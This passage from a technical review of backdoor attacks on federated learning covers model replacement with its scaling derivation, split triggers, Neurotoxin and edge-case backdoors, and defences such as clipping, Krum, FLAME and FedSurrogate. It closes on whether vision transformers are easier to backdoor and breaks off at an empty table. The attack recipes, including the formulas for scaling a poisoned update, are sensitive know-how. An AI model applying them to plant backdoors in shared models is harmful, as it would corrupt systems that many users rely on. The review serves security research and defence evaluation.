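Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of dilution in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training pictures of clothes and shoes. They divided the pictures among ten participants, who all took part in every round. One participant added as many as 1,000 copies of a single mislabeled picture to their own data, but the shared model never learned the false label. In ordinary training, Chen, Liu and their co-authors had needed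 only about 50 poisoned images for some of their attacks.

This attacker changed only the training examples, which is data poisoning. A participant can also corrupt the update itself, which is model poisoning, because they control everything that happens on their own device: the data, the number of passes through it, the size of the training steps and the weights sent to the server. They can change tactics from round to round too.

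Model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, since the attacker can train on poisoned images and submit the result unchanged. It also allows updates that the prescribed training would be very unlikely to produce from any data, such as an update 100 times the normal size.

### Deriving the replacement update

In model replacement, the attacker tries to replace the shared model, G, with their own model, X, in a single round. X has to classify ordinary images well and also contain the backdoor. The attacker makes X by training G on a mixture of clean and triggered images. They don't need enough data to train an accurate classifier from scratch, because G is already accurate.

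They then work out what to submit. Write L for the attacker's submission and S for the sum of the honest updates. The attacker wants the averaging rule to give X:

X = G + (η/n)[(L − G) + S]

Solving for L gives

L = G + (n/η)(X − G) − S

The attacker knows G and X but not S. Early in training, S is large because all the participants are learning the same basic things. Near convergence, the honest updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each person's data, so they point in different directions and roughly cancel. The attacker can then leave S out and submit

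G + γ(X − G), where γ = n/η

The server's multiplication by η/n undoes the attacker's multiplication by n/η. Putting this submission back into the averaging rule shows how large the remaining error is:

G′ = X + (η/n)S

So the honest updates don't have to cancel exactly. They move X by the same small step by which they would have moved G.

With n = 100 and η = 1, γ is 100. In the one-weight example, the attacker submits 2.0 + 100 × 0.5 = 52, and the server computes 2.0 + 50/100 = 2.5. If the honest updates add up to 0.9 instead of zero, the result is 2.509.

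| The attacker submits | Result if honest updates cancel | Result if they add up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (unscaled) | 2.005 | 2.014 |
| 27 (scaled by 50) | 2.25 | 2.259 |
| 52 (scaled by 100) | 2.5 | 2.509 |

Scaling by 50 moves the weight halfway, which can be enough for a backdoor. In a test on a word-prediction model, Bagdasaryan and colleagues got a high ASR with factors below 100. Factors well above 100 did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy, so an attacker who doesn't know n or η can try different factors.

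Two attackers in the same round have to split the required change between them. If each submits 27, the weight moves to the target of 2.5, but if each submits 52, it overshoots to 3.0.

The size of γ depends on the server's settings. If the server takes a plain average of ten local models, then η = n/m and γ is only 10. The factor was 100 in the 2018 experiments because the server used a smaller η.

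### Green cars labelled as birds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with a small CNN. They divided the 50,000 training images unevenly among the 100 participants, to imitate the differences between real users. The attacker wanted the shared model to label certain cars as birds, and the researchers tried three semantic triggers that already occur in the dataset:

- green paint (30 images)
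- racing stripes (21 images)
- a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (12 images).

The attacker trained on all but three of the images with the chosen feature, adding slight noise to them and mixing 20 into each batch of 64. The attacker made six passes through their data, while an honest participant made two, but took smaller steps, which kept the backdoored model X close to the global model G.

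In the first experiment, the attacker took part in only one round. The ASR immediately rose to almost 100%, then gradually declined as honest training continued. Clean accuracy did not fall. When the attacker used only data poisoning, one round was not enough to introduce the backdoor.

The researchers had moved all the images with the trigger to the attacker, which made the test easier for the attacker because no honest participant had an image of a green car labelled "car". They report that the attack still works when honest participants have similar images, but the model loses the backdoor sooner.

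The researchers measured the ASR on 1,000 test pictures, all made by rotating and cropping the three held-out images. A result near 100% therefore shows that the backdoor works reliably on three cars the attacker did not train on, but gives only a rough idea of how well it would work on green cars in general.

In the second experiment, the server chose participants at random for 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the ASR over those rounds. An attacker who used model replacement and controlled 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. One participant in 100 would submit about ten updates over the 100 rounds, while 20 would submit about 200 in total. Model replacement therefore achieved the same result with about a twentieth of the malicious updates.

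The group also attacked a model that suggests the next word as someone types, using posts by 83,293 Reddit users as the participants' data. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single update could plant ten such backdoors, each with an ASR of at least 90%, while reducing ordinary accuracy by less than 1%.

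With random selection, an attacker controlling about eight of the Reddit users achieved an average ASR of 50% through model replacement. The paper gives the number needed for data poisoning as 400 of 80,000 participants (0.5%) in the introduction, but as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results section. Model replacement needed either 50 or 250 times fewer participants, depending on which figure is right.

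### The pixel pattern from BadNets

To compare with earlier work, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried a pixel pattern like those in *BadNets*, again with "bird" as the target class. With data poisoning alone, the ASR stayed at 10%, which is what an attack with no effect would score when the test includes target-class images. The pattern worked about as well as the semantic triggers with model replacement.

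But this attacker needed far more data, because the pattern had to work on pictures of anything, and with too few clean images the model labelled almost everything as a bird. The researchers gave the attacker 20,000 clean images, about 30 times the 640 used for the green cars and equal in number to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary participant would not have that many, so this result is weaker evidence that any single participant can plant a backdoor.

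Plain poisoning does not always fail either. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review with 875 new training runs, also used 100 participants with ten per round, but its server took a plain average, so each update had a weight of a tenth rather than a hundredth. Four participants trained on data poisoned with a pixel pattern and did not scale their updates. In a calibration run, this gave an ASR of at least 90% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although the attackers did no more local training than the other participants. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed below 90% even when the attackers trained for three times as long.

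Repetition explains part of this. In the main tests the attack lasted for 200 rounds, so the four attackers could expect to submit about 80 updates in total. Suppose an attacker aims for 2.5 in the one-weight example every time the server picks them, and the other updates cancel. Ten turns move the weight from 2.0 to 2.05 if each turn covers a hundredth of the remaining distance to 2.5, and to 2.33 if each covers a tenth.

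It also casts doubt on Bhagoji and colleagues' explanation for their failed data-poisoning test. They attribute the failure to averaging, but their attacker also had a tenth of the weight and took part in every round. The target may matter as much. Their attacker wanted one ordinary picture misclassified, and honest participants had many similar pictures with correct labels, which would push the model back towards the correct label. No honest participant has images with a pixel-pattern trigger, so honest training is less likely to remove the model's response to it.

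### Boosting only the malicious part

Bhagoji and colleagues propose an attack that also multiplies the attacker's update to offset the dilution caused by averaging. Their attacker wants the shared model to classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This is not strictly a backdoor, since there is no trigger.

In the simplest version, the attacker starts from the shared model, trains for five steps on the sandal with the label "sneaker", and multiplies the update by ten, because each of the ten participants has a tenth of the weight. Bhagoji and co-authors call this explicit boosting. They also tried leaving the scaling to the training algorithm, by having it optimise the averaged model, but this worked much less well.

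With explicit boosting, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 63% confidence in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4. It still learned to classify the other pictures well. The attacker did better by also estimating S, the sum of the honest updates. When the attacker assumed S would be the same as in the previous round and allowed for it in training, the confidence in round 2 rose to 82%.

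Bhagoji and colleagues' attack differs from model replacement mainly when the attacker also trains on ordinary images, which makes the update look more like an honest one. Model replacement scales up everything the attacker has learned, while Bhagoji and colleagues boost only the malicious part. This difference matters a great deal early in training but hardly matters near convergence, because little ordinary learning is left to scale up.

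Suppose a server takes a plain average of ten participants' models, and ordinary training would move one weight from 2.0 to 3.0 in every model. The attacker wants to add 0.5 to that weight to create the backdoor, so the target is 3.5.

- If the attacker scales the whole change of 1.5 by ten, they submit an update of 15. The nine honest updates add 9. The average is 2.4, and the weight lands at 4.4, well past the target.
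- If the attacker scales only the 0.5, they submit 1 + 5 = 6. With the honest 9, the average is 1.5, and the weight lands at exactly 3.5.

The overshoot in the first case comes from counting the ordinary learning twice, once in the attacker's scaled update and once in the honest ones. In a real network, the ordinary and malicious parts of an update are mixed. Bhagoji and colleagues keep them apart during training, either by giving the error on the sandal ten times the normal weight or by alternating between the two goals and multiplying only the changes made for the sandal.

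Bhagoji and colleagues write that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it works in any round, but agree that it works better late in training and that the model soon forgets backdoors from very early rounds. They also object that boosting requires the attacker to take part in every round and doesn't work on large networks. The main Fashion-MNIST test can't settle either objection, because it used a three-layer CNN and the attacker took part in every round. Boosting the malicious part is the better choice early in training, but only model replacement has been shown to plant a backdoor in a single round.

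### Splitting the trigger among several attackers

An attacker who controls several participants can give them all the same trigger. In *DBA* ("distributed backdoor attack"), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) instead gave each participant a different piece of the trigger. For images, the full trigger was four short white bars near the top left corner. Each of four malicious participants trained with only one bar, and the researchers then tested the shared model with all four bars.

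In one set of tests, the attackers took part in every round without scaling their updates. In another, each attacker used model replacement once. The paper prints the scaling factor as η/N, which is inverted and would shrink the update, but the experiments use a factor of 100. On MNIST, the four attackers submitted their updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and a single attacker with the full trigger submitted one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger had an ASR of 89%, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger.

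To make the comparison fairer, Xie and colleagues gave the four attackers combined about the same total number of trigger pixels in their training images as the single attacker. But the four attackers replaced the shared model four times and the single attacker only once, so the 68-point difference could come from the extra updates.

An appendix to *DBA* gives the single attacker four updates, each with a quarter of the poisoned images per batch. The split trigger did better on MNIST and a set of loan records, while the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The appendix calls this comparison not totally fair, because one participant attacks four times. A second version cut the attacker's whole dataset to a quarter for each update, and the split trigger then lasted longer on the three image sets.

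The attackers also have to submit their updates in different rounds. When all four submitted at once, the shared model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed. This follows from the averaging rule, because each update is large enough to replace the model on its own.

Lian and colleagues looked for the missing comparison in 19 studies of attacks by several participants, and found none that tested a split trigger against the same number of attackers with the full trigger. They ran it themselves, with three kinds of attack:

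- one attacker with the full trigger
- four attackers with the full trigger
- four attackers with one piece each.

Going from one attacker to four or more raised the ASR in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split-trigger and whole-trigger attacks had the same opportunity to tune their training.

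They also imitated the test on CIFAR-10 with four scaled updates. After 100 rounds of honest training, the split trigger's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker with one update, which agrees with *DBA*. But the ASR of four attackers with the full trigger was 22.8 points higher than that of the single attacker, and one attacker who submitted four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. The advantage in *DBA* therefore seems to come mainly from attacking four times. The imitation did not match every setting of the original, and each comparison in the review used at most five runs, but the effect of adding attackers was large and always in the same direction.

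Splitting can still help if the pieces are far apart. With the bars in the four corners, the split trigger beat the full one in every run on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 it was 16.6 points ahead after 100 honest rounds with one network and 10 points ahead with another. Xie and colleagues, however, had found a low ASR with the pieces in the corners, and suggested that a CNN's small filters cannot connect pieces so far apart. The results may differ because their attackers each sent one scaled update, while most of the 2026 tests used many unscaled ones. The corner layout also did very badly in the 2026 tests on small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, where the attackers trained only briefly.

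Lian and colleagues found no model that needed every piece of the trigger, although the suggestion about filters assumes that models do. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective piece alone typically reached 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, a single bar had an ASR of at least 80%. In an example from *DBA*, by contrast, the model still classifies a handwritten 4 correctly with any one of the bars, and classifies it as a 2 only with all four.

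## How long a federated backdoor lasts and what stops it

A scaled update can plant a backdoor in one round, but the backdoor fades as the honest participants keep training. This fading matters most to an attacker who gets few turns. In the Reddit test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server picked 100 of the 83,293 users each round, so the eight attackers could expect only about one turn in 100 rounds. Their ASR still averaged 50%, so the backdoor from one or two updates must have kept working for much of that time.

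The durability of a backdoor is how long it keeps working after the attacker's last update. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measures it as a lifespan, the number of rounds until the ASR falls below a threshold, usually 50%, but its formula gives the last round in which the ASR is above the threshold. The two definitions differ if the ASR falls and then recovers, as it did in the CIFAR-10 tests with semantic triggers. Bagdasaryan and his co-authors think it recovered because the attacker's small training steps kept the backdoored model close to the old shared model, in a region where most models have no backdoor. Honest training first moved the shared model away from the backdoor, then often moved it back.

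### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Honest participants remove a backdoor through ordinary training. Suppose an attacker has moved one weight from 2.0 to 2.5, and the best value for ordinary images is still 2.0. Honest training then pulls the weight back towards 2.0. If each round closes 10% of the remaining gap, half of the attacker's change is gone after seven rounds, compared with 69 rounds if each closes 1%. A backdoor therefore lasts longest in weights that honest training hardly changes.

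How long a backdoor lasts depends on when the attacker plants it. Early in training, honest updates add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor, but later they mostly cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. The backdoor soon disappeared when they planted it very early, but tended to last a long time when they planted it after round 1,000. An attacker therefore has about 90% of the run to choose from, and more rounds if the operator keeps training the model after release.

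Rare triggers also last longer. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words. Participants change only the embeddings of words in their own data, so few of them change those of a rare trigger phrase. A backdoor that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" faded faster than others, although it still worked for more than 20 rounds. On images, the striped-wall trigger outlasted the green-car trigger, possibly because honest participants had more pictures resembling green cars.

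### Using weights that others leave alone

Zhang and his co-authors designed an attack called Neurotoxin to make backdoors last even when the trigger is common. A small number of weights account for most of the change in each round, so the attacker finds the weights that changed most in the last combined update and trains the backdoor without altering them. Leaving out about 1% of the weights can be enough. If the attacker leaves out too many, the backdoor becomes hard to learn and its lifespan shortens again.

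In one test on Reddit posts, the ASR stayed above 50% for 67 rounds with Neurotoxin and 11 without it. The advantage was greatest for common triggers. Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 123 with a three-word trigger, and from 32 to 122 with a single common word. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and handwritten characters, but they mainly analyzed word prediction. They report that backdoors usually lasted two to five times as long with Neurotoxin.

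Neurotoxin is more sensitive to random noise than an ordinary attack, probably because noise also disturbs the weights that honest participants leave alone. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the backdoor's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41 with Neurotoxin, and from 17 to 13 without it. Even with the noise, the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted about three times as long as the ordinary one. A defence that applies only the largest changes in each update, and so discards most of what Neurotoxin adds, weakened the attack on the Reddit dataset but did not stop it.

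### Is federated learning vulnerable by design?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that federated learning is "generically vulnerable" to model poisoning, for three reasons:

- Among thousands or millions of participants, some will be malicious.
- Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server cannot look for malicious ones.
- Honest updates vary so much that a malicious one would not stand out even if the server could see it.

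The designers of federated learning accept that some participants will be malicious. But if the server has any defence, an attacker may need several malicious participants in one round, or need to be picked often. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that a realistic phone system might have ten million users or more and pick 100 to 1,000 per round. An attacker who controlled 1,000 of ten million phones would then have one picked about once every ten to 100 rounds.

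Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Suppose two participants want to submit 3 and 5. They agree on a secret random number, say 40. The first adds it to 3 and sends 43, and the second subtracts it from 5 and sends −35. The server adds the two and gets 8, the correct sum, without learning either value. The protocol exists because an update can reveal a participant's training data, but it also prevents the server from detecting or tracing a malicious update.

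In systems that use secure aggregation, the server still sees the new shared model and can test it for backdoors like any other finished model, with the limits described earlier. The server can also restrict the size of updates it cannot see. Sun and colleagues suggest that participants could prove cryptographically that their updates are below a size limit, although in 2019 nobody knew how to do this efficiently.

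Honest updates vary more on some datasets than on others. *FTA* (2023), an attack paper, reports typical update sizes of 1.2 on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset sorted by writer, and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST at the same point in training. A size limit based on the average update stopped earlier attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but *FTA* found it too loose to stop them on FEMNIST.

The attacker can also choose a backdoor that needs only a small update. For the backdoor "pasta from Astoria is delicious", Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured an update of size 53. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" reduced the size to 27, but replacing only "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 90. An attacker can also train an update to look ordinary. Qiao (2025), in *Security of Visual Neural Networks*, argues that existing attacks leave anomalies that a server can detect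 with careful checks, and presents an attack designed to hide them.

### Clipping and noise

A server can limit every participant's influence without deciding who is malicious. In norm clipping, it multiplies each update by

min(1, S / ‖L − G‖)

where L − G is the update, as before, and ‖L − G‖ is its size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Updates no larger than S stay as they are, and larger ones shrink to S. If S is 3, an update of size 60 shrinks to a twentieth of its size. In a plain average of 30 participants, a single participant can then move the shared model by at most 3/30, or 0.1.

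The server can also add random noise to the average to mask small changes that remain after clipping. Clipping and adding noise are the two steps of participant-level differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from the model about one participant. Privacy usually requires much more noise than these defences use.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this defence on word prediction with 1,000 participants per round and an attacker who knew the clipping limit. The attack still worked when 5% of the participants in a round were malicious, although some trigger sentences worked much better than others. The researchers left five of the ten sentences out of the noise test because they needed updates above its clipping limit of 15. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped the attack but also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

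The paper concludes that the defence only partly works. Still, even with loose clipping, the attack needs 50 attackers in the same round (5% of 1,000 participants), while one was enough without a defence.

### Krum and the median

Other servers replace the average with a rule less sensitive to extreme values. Krum (Blanchard et al., 2017) picks a single participant's model as the next shared model. If n participants submit models and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious, Krum adds up the distances from each model to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the model with the lowest total.

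Krum can help the attacker. Near convergence, honest updates point in largely unrelated directions. Two honest updates of size 1 at right angles are √2, or about 1.41, apart. A malicious update of size 0.2 at right angles to both is only √1.04, or about 1.02, from each. Krum is therefore more likely to select a backdoored model if it is close to the current shared model. Because Krum doesn't average the models, the attacker doesn't need to scale up the malicious update. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum was very likely to select the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the participants. Krum also exposes one participant's model to everyone, which defeats the purpose of secure aggregation.

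A server can take the median of each weight instead of the average. If five participants submit 1.98, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 52 for one weight, the average is 12.0 but the median is 2.01. This stops model replacement by a small minority. But in a test without any attack, median aggregation cut word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

The embeddings may explain much of this loss. Participants don't change the embedding of a word missing from their data. If fewer than half of the participants in a round use a word, the median change to its embedding is zero, and the model learns nothing about it in that round. The median excludes unusual changes whether they come from an attacker or an honest participant.

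### Can simple defences be enough?

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treating each person as one participant and using 30 per round. Dividing the data by writer reflects real differences between users, unlike the artificial divisions in most earlier tests. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which made the backdoor harder to keep in the model.

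Without a defence, the attack depended heavily on the share of malicious participants and became weaker when that share fell below 1%. The researchers tested clipping, which limits the size of each update, against an attacker who took part in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all participants being malicious. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack by itself, but adding a little noise weakened it further.

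This is good evidence that a well-chosen limit can stop a known attack with little downside. But a 7 is a difficult target for an attacker because honest participants have many images of 7s, which isn't true of images with a pixel-pattern trigger. Sun and co-authors acknowledge that an attacker might find a better update within the limit or plan across several rounds.

These defenses worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping left the ASR at 60% to 70% on three Reddit tasks and at 43% on a set of tweets. Adding weak noise lowered the ASR on the tweets to 35%. Clipping is even less effective if the trigger is a rare word. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), clipping slowed such a backdoor during training, but the final ASR was nearly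 the same as without clipping. Noise strong enough to visibly reduce the model's ordinary performance still left the ASR at about 75%.

### Edge-case backdoors

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, answered Sun and his co-authors with backdoors that affect only unusual inputs. They define an edge-case set as examples whose inputs each have a probability of at most p under the ordinary distribution, where p is small but above zero. They exclude zero because inputs that never occur are easier to detect. Their examples include:

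- Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck"
- 7s from a Swedish collection of handwritten digits, labelled "1"
- people in traditional Cretan costume, given a wrong label.

An ordinary model would usually classify these pictures correctly, but few honest participants have similar ones, so honest training rarely corrects the backdoor. Wang and co-authors report that the attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious, and withstood clipping, weak noise and Krum. In some of the attacks, the attacker only had to poison local data and then train normally. The researchers don't claim their attacks beat every defence.

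They also prove, under certain conditions, that a model with adversarial examples can be backdoored through a small change to its weights. A single layer shows why. Suppose the layer multiplies an image x by a grid of weights W, and adding a small change δ to the image makes the model misclassify it. The attacker can leave the image alone and instead add to the weights

ΔW = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here xᵀ is x written as a row. Multiplying ΔW by x gives Wδ, so the new layer produces the same output for the original image as the old layer did for the altered one. A smaller δ means a smaller change to the weights. This change can also affect the layer's output for other images, but not for an image at right angles to x. An unusual image is more likely to contain something that other images lack, which makes it easier to change its label without changing theirs.

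The same paper also shows that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This worst-case result does not rule out a test that works on most real models.

An edge-case backdoor affects few inputs, so Wang and colleagues expect it to harm small groups of users more than the general public. They also point out that a server that rejects unusual updates will exclude honest people with unusual data, who may be the same people an edge-case attack would harm.

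### Server defences since 2022

FLAME, published in 2022, combines several of these ideas. The server groups similar updates, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest and adds noise. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with FLAME and several later ones. In their main tests, all 20 participants joined every round, and four were malicious. The attackers' trigger was a small square, which they used whole, split among themselves or combined with Neurotoxin.

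The table gives averages over the three attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column is for data divided evenly among the participants, and the others are for data divided unevenly.

| Defence | Malicious participants caught (%) | Honest participants wrongly flagged (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | ASR, even data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.1 | 81.9 | 72.7 |
| FLAME (2022) | 99.9 | 31.9 | 83.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
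| AlignIns (2025) | 33.0 | 41.5 | 87.6 | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| SPMC (2025) | 1.0 | 7.2 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 |
| FedSurrogate (2026) | 99.4 | 7.5 | 87.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

AlignIns, which compares the directions of the updates, almost eliminated the backdoor when participants had similar data but failed against two of the three attacks when their data differed. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced the ASR to 0.2% even with uneven data, so uneven data does not always help the attacker. SPMC, which gives more weight to participants whose updates agree, hardly worked with either kind of data. These results come from a competitor's tests, and each method's developers might have chosen better settings.

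FLAME stopped the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy by nearly seven points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. In every test, it wrongly flagged between 31.4% and 32.0% of honest participants, or about five out of 16. This rate was nearly constant across four datasets, which suggests that FLAME kept a fixed number of participants regardless of how much their updates varied.

FedSurrogate uses the observation that a backdoor is often concentrated in a few layers. It works in three stages:

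1. The server finds the five layers on which participants' updates disagree most, groups the participants by their updates to those layers, and provisionally trusts the largest group.
2. It compares each participant's update with the average direction and keeps a running score across rounds. Using these scores, it removes some participants from the trusted group and readmits others.
3. For each participant still under suspicion, it replaces the five layers with those of a similar trusted participant and includes the result at a reduced weight.

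On all four image datasets, the average ASR was below 2%, and clean accuracy was at most about three points lower than without a defence. Three attacks designed to avoid this kind of detection reached an ASR of at most 2.5%, although one made the server flag 16% of honest participants on CIFAR-10. The defence still worked when 35% of participants were malicious. The ASR rose to 15% with 40% malicious participants and to 75% with 45%.

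The FedSurrogate paper claims the lowest rate of false alarms in every test, but its results contradict this. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FedSurrogate caught 98.8% of malicious participants and wrongly flagged 7.9% of honest ones, while an older method called FoolsGold caught 99.8% and wrongly flagged 1.0%.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, tested a defence called FedBBA on German and Belgian traffic signs. They simulated 300 participants, with 40 per round and up to 30% of them malicious. The server looks for a direction in which a few updates lie unusually far from the rest, as measured by kurtosis (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance). The fourth power gives outliers a large effect. The server then lowers the reputation of suspicious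 participants, so their later updates count for less. With FedBBA, the attack success rate was about 1% to 11%, compared with 23% to 76% for two earlier defences, and clean accuracy was about 95% to 98%.

Both 2026 defences require access to individual updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Zhang and colleagues say this is why deployed systems do not use detection methods. Scores and reputations also require participants to return often. In the FedBBA tests, each participant took part about every seven or eight rounds. If each round used 1,000 of ten million phones, the average phone would take part once every 10,000 rounds, and the server would have almost no history to judge it by.

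### How realistic is the attacker?

Wehbi and colleagues repeat a common objection to model replacement, that it is less realistic than sending poisoned updates over many rounds because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over how the server combines updates. Wang and colleagues made a milder version of this objection in 2020, writing that the attacker needs a model close to convergence and near-perfect knowledge of details such as the number of users.

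In the attack that Bagdasaryan and co-authors described, the attacker controls only the compromised devices and what they submit, and the server follows its normal rule, so the claim about access is wrong for this attack. The attacker's knowledge also need not be as exact as claimed, because the attack tolerates scaling factors that are too small or too large. The model is normally close to convergence if the operator keeps training it after release.

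A better objection is that an attacker would need to control many devices. Google has used federated learning for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri, and Sun and colleagues consider ten million users realistic for a phone system. In a system that size, an attacker would need to control 500,000 phones to make up 5% of an average round, and 50,000 to make up the 0.5% used in the edge-case tests. In 2022, Shejwalkar and co-authors argued that poisoning attacks on federated learning are ineffective. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an attacker can compromise less than 1% of devices, but they reply that this argument rests mainly on attacks that try to ruin the whole model, which need more influence than a backdoor does.

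All these experiments are simulations, many with only 20 to 300 participants. Their percentages can be misleading when applied to phones, because 20% malicious means four attackers among 20 participants but two million among ten million phones. If the server of a large phone system clips updates tightly, model replacement by a few devices is unlikely to work, although a patient attacker might still succeed with a rare trigger.

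Small federations are more exposed. Hospitals also use federated learning, and in a group of 20, one compromised hospital makes up 5% of the participants in every round. However, the hospitals know each other and could agree to let the server inspect individual updates. This would make the 2026 defences usable, but the hospitals would give up some privacy.

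## Are vision transformers easier to backdoor than convolutional networks?

*BadNets* and most of the federated experiments used CNNs, but many newer image models are vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and use attention to relate them. Researchers at Google introduced ViTs in 2020, and several groups have since argued that they are easier to backdoor than CNNs.

### How a vision transformer reads an image

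A typical ViT cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it contains 768 numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned weights to get a list of features for the patch. It then adds a position code, a list of numbers that depends only on where the patch was in the image. Attention ignores order, so without position codes the model would give the same answer if the patches were shuffled.

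In each attention layer, the model computes three lists from the features of every patch i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then updates the patch in three steps:

1. It compares the patch's query with the key of every patch j, which gives a score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the lists.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).
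3. It adds up the values of all the patches in these proportions, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and uses the result to update the features of patch i.

If all 196 patches have the same score, each has a weight of 1/196, or 0.5%. If one patch contains a trigger and its score is 5 higher than the rest, its weight becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 195), or 43%. The same can happen when the layer updates every other patch, so a trigger in one corner can affect the features of the whole image within a single layer.

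In a CNN, a three-by-three filter reaches only one pixel in each direction. CNNs shrink the image between layers, which extends the reach of later filters, but information still takes many layers to cross the image.

This difference alone doesn't make a backdoor easier to learn. Many CNNs end by averaging their features over all positions, so a filter that detects a sticker in the corner can influence the prediction without first affecting features elsewhere in the image.

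### Attack success rates compared

The claim that ViTs are more vulnerable has two premises. One is that the same poisoning gives a higher attack success rate on ViTs than on CNNs, and the other is that attention causes the difference.

Doan and colleagues tested the first premise on two ViTs and three CNNs. The ViTs were the original design and DeiT, which needs less training data. The CNNs were VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT, a large network that Google designed for pre-training. All five had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned them on datasets in which less than 10% of the images had a *BadNets* patch and a false label.

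| ASR with a *BadNets* patch (%) | ViT | DeiT | BiT | ResNet18 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| German traffic signs | 96.5 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.0 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 88.6 |

The original ViT had the highest attack success rate (ASR) on all three datasets, but it was never more than 2.1 points ahead of ResNet18. VGG11 was the only model far behind, and only on Tiny ImageNet and traffic signs. DeiT had a lower ASR than BiT and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. With WaNet's warping trigger, every model had an ASR above 98%, and BiT matched or slightly beat the ViT on each dataset.

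Doan and his co-authors conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, which is fair for the original ViT with a patch trigger. But an attack that almost always succeeds can't show which model is easier to backdoor. Comparing the models requires a weaker attack, with an ASR well below 100%.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used hidden triggers, which never appear in the poisoned images, and froze every pre-trained layer except the last. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 600 poisoned images and tested whether a 30-by-30-pixel patch made the model classify images from one class as the other. The poisoning rate was about 0.05%, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images, so nearly a third of the images with the target label were poisoned.

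The ASR was 61.4% for ViT-Base and 34.8% for ResNet50, compared with 0% for clean models. Results varied a lot between pairs of classes, with a standard deviation of 15 points for ViT-Base and 17 for ResNet50, and each pair's figure seems to be based on only 50 test images. The difference is still convincing because both models were tested on the same ten pairs, and ViT-Base had the higher ASR on nine of them and tied on the tenth.

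In a 2024 follow-up, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues extended the comparison to *BadNets* patches and WaNet and added one more model design. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model | How it combines information across the image | *BadNets* patch | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
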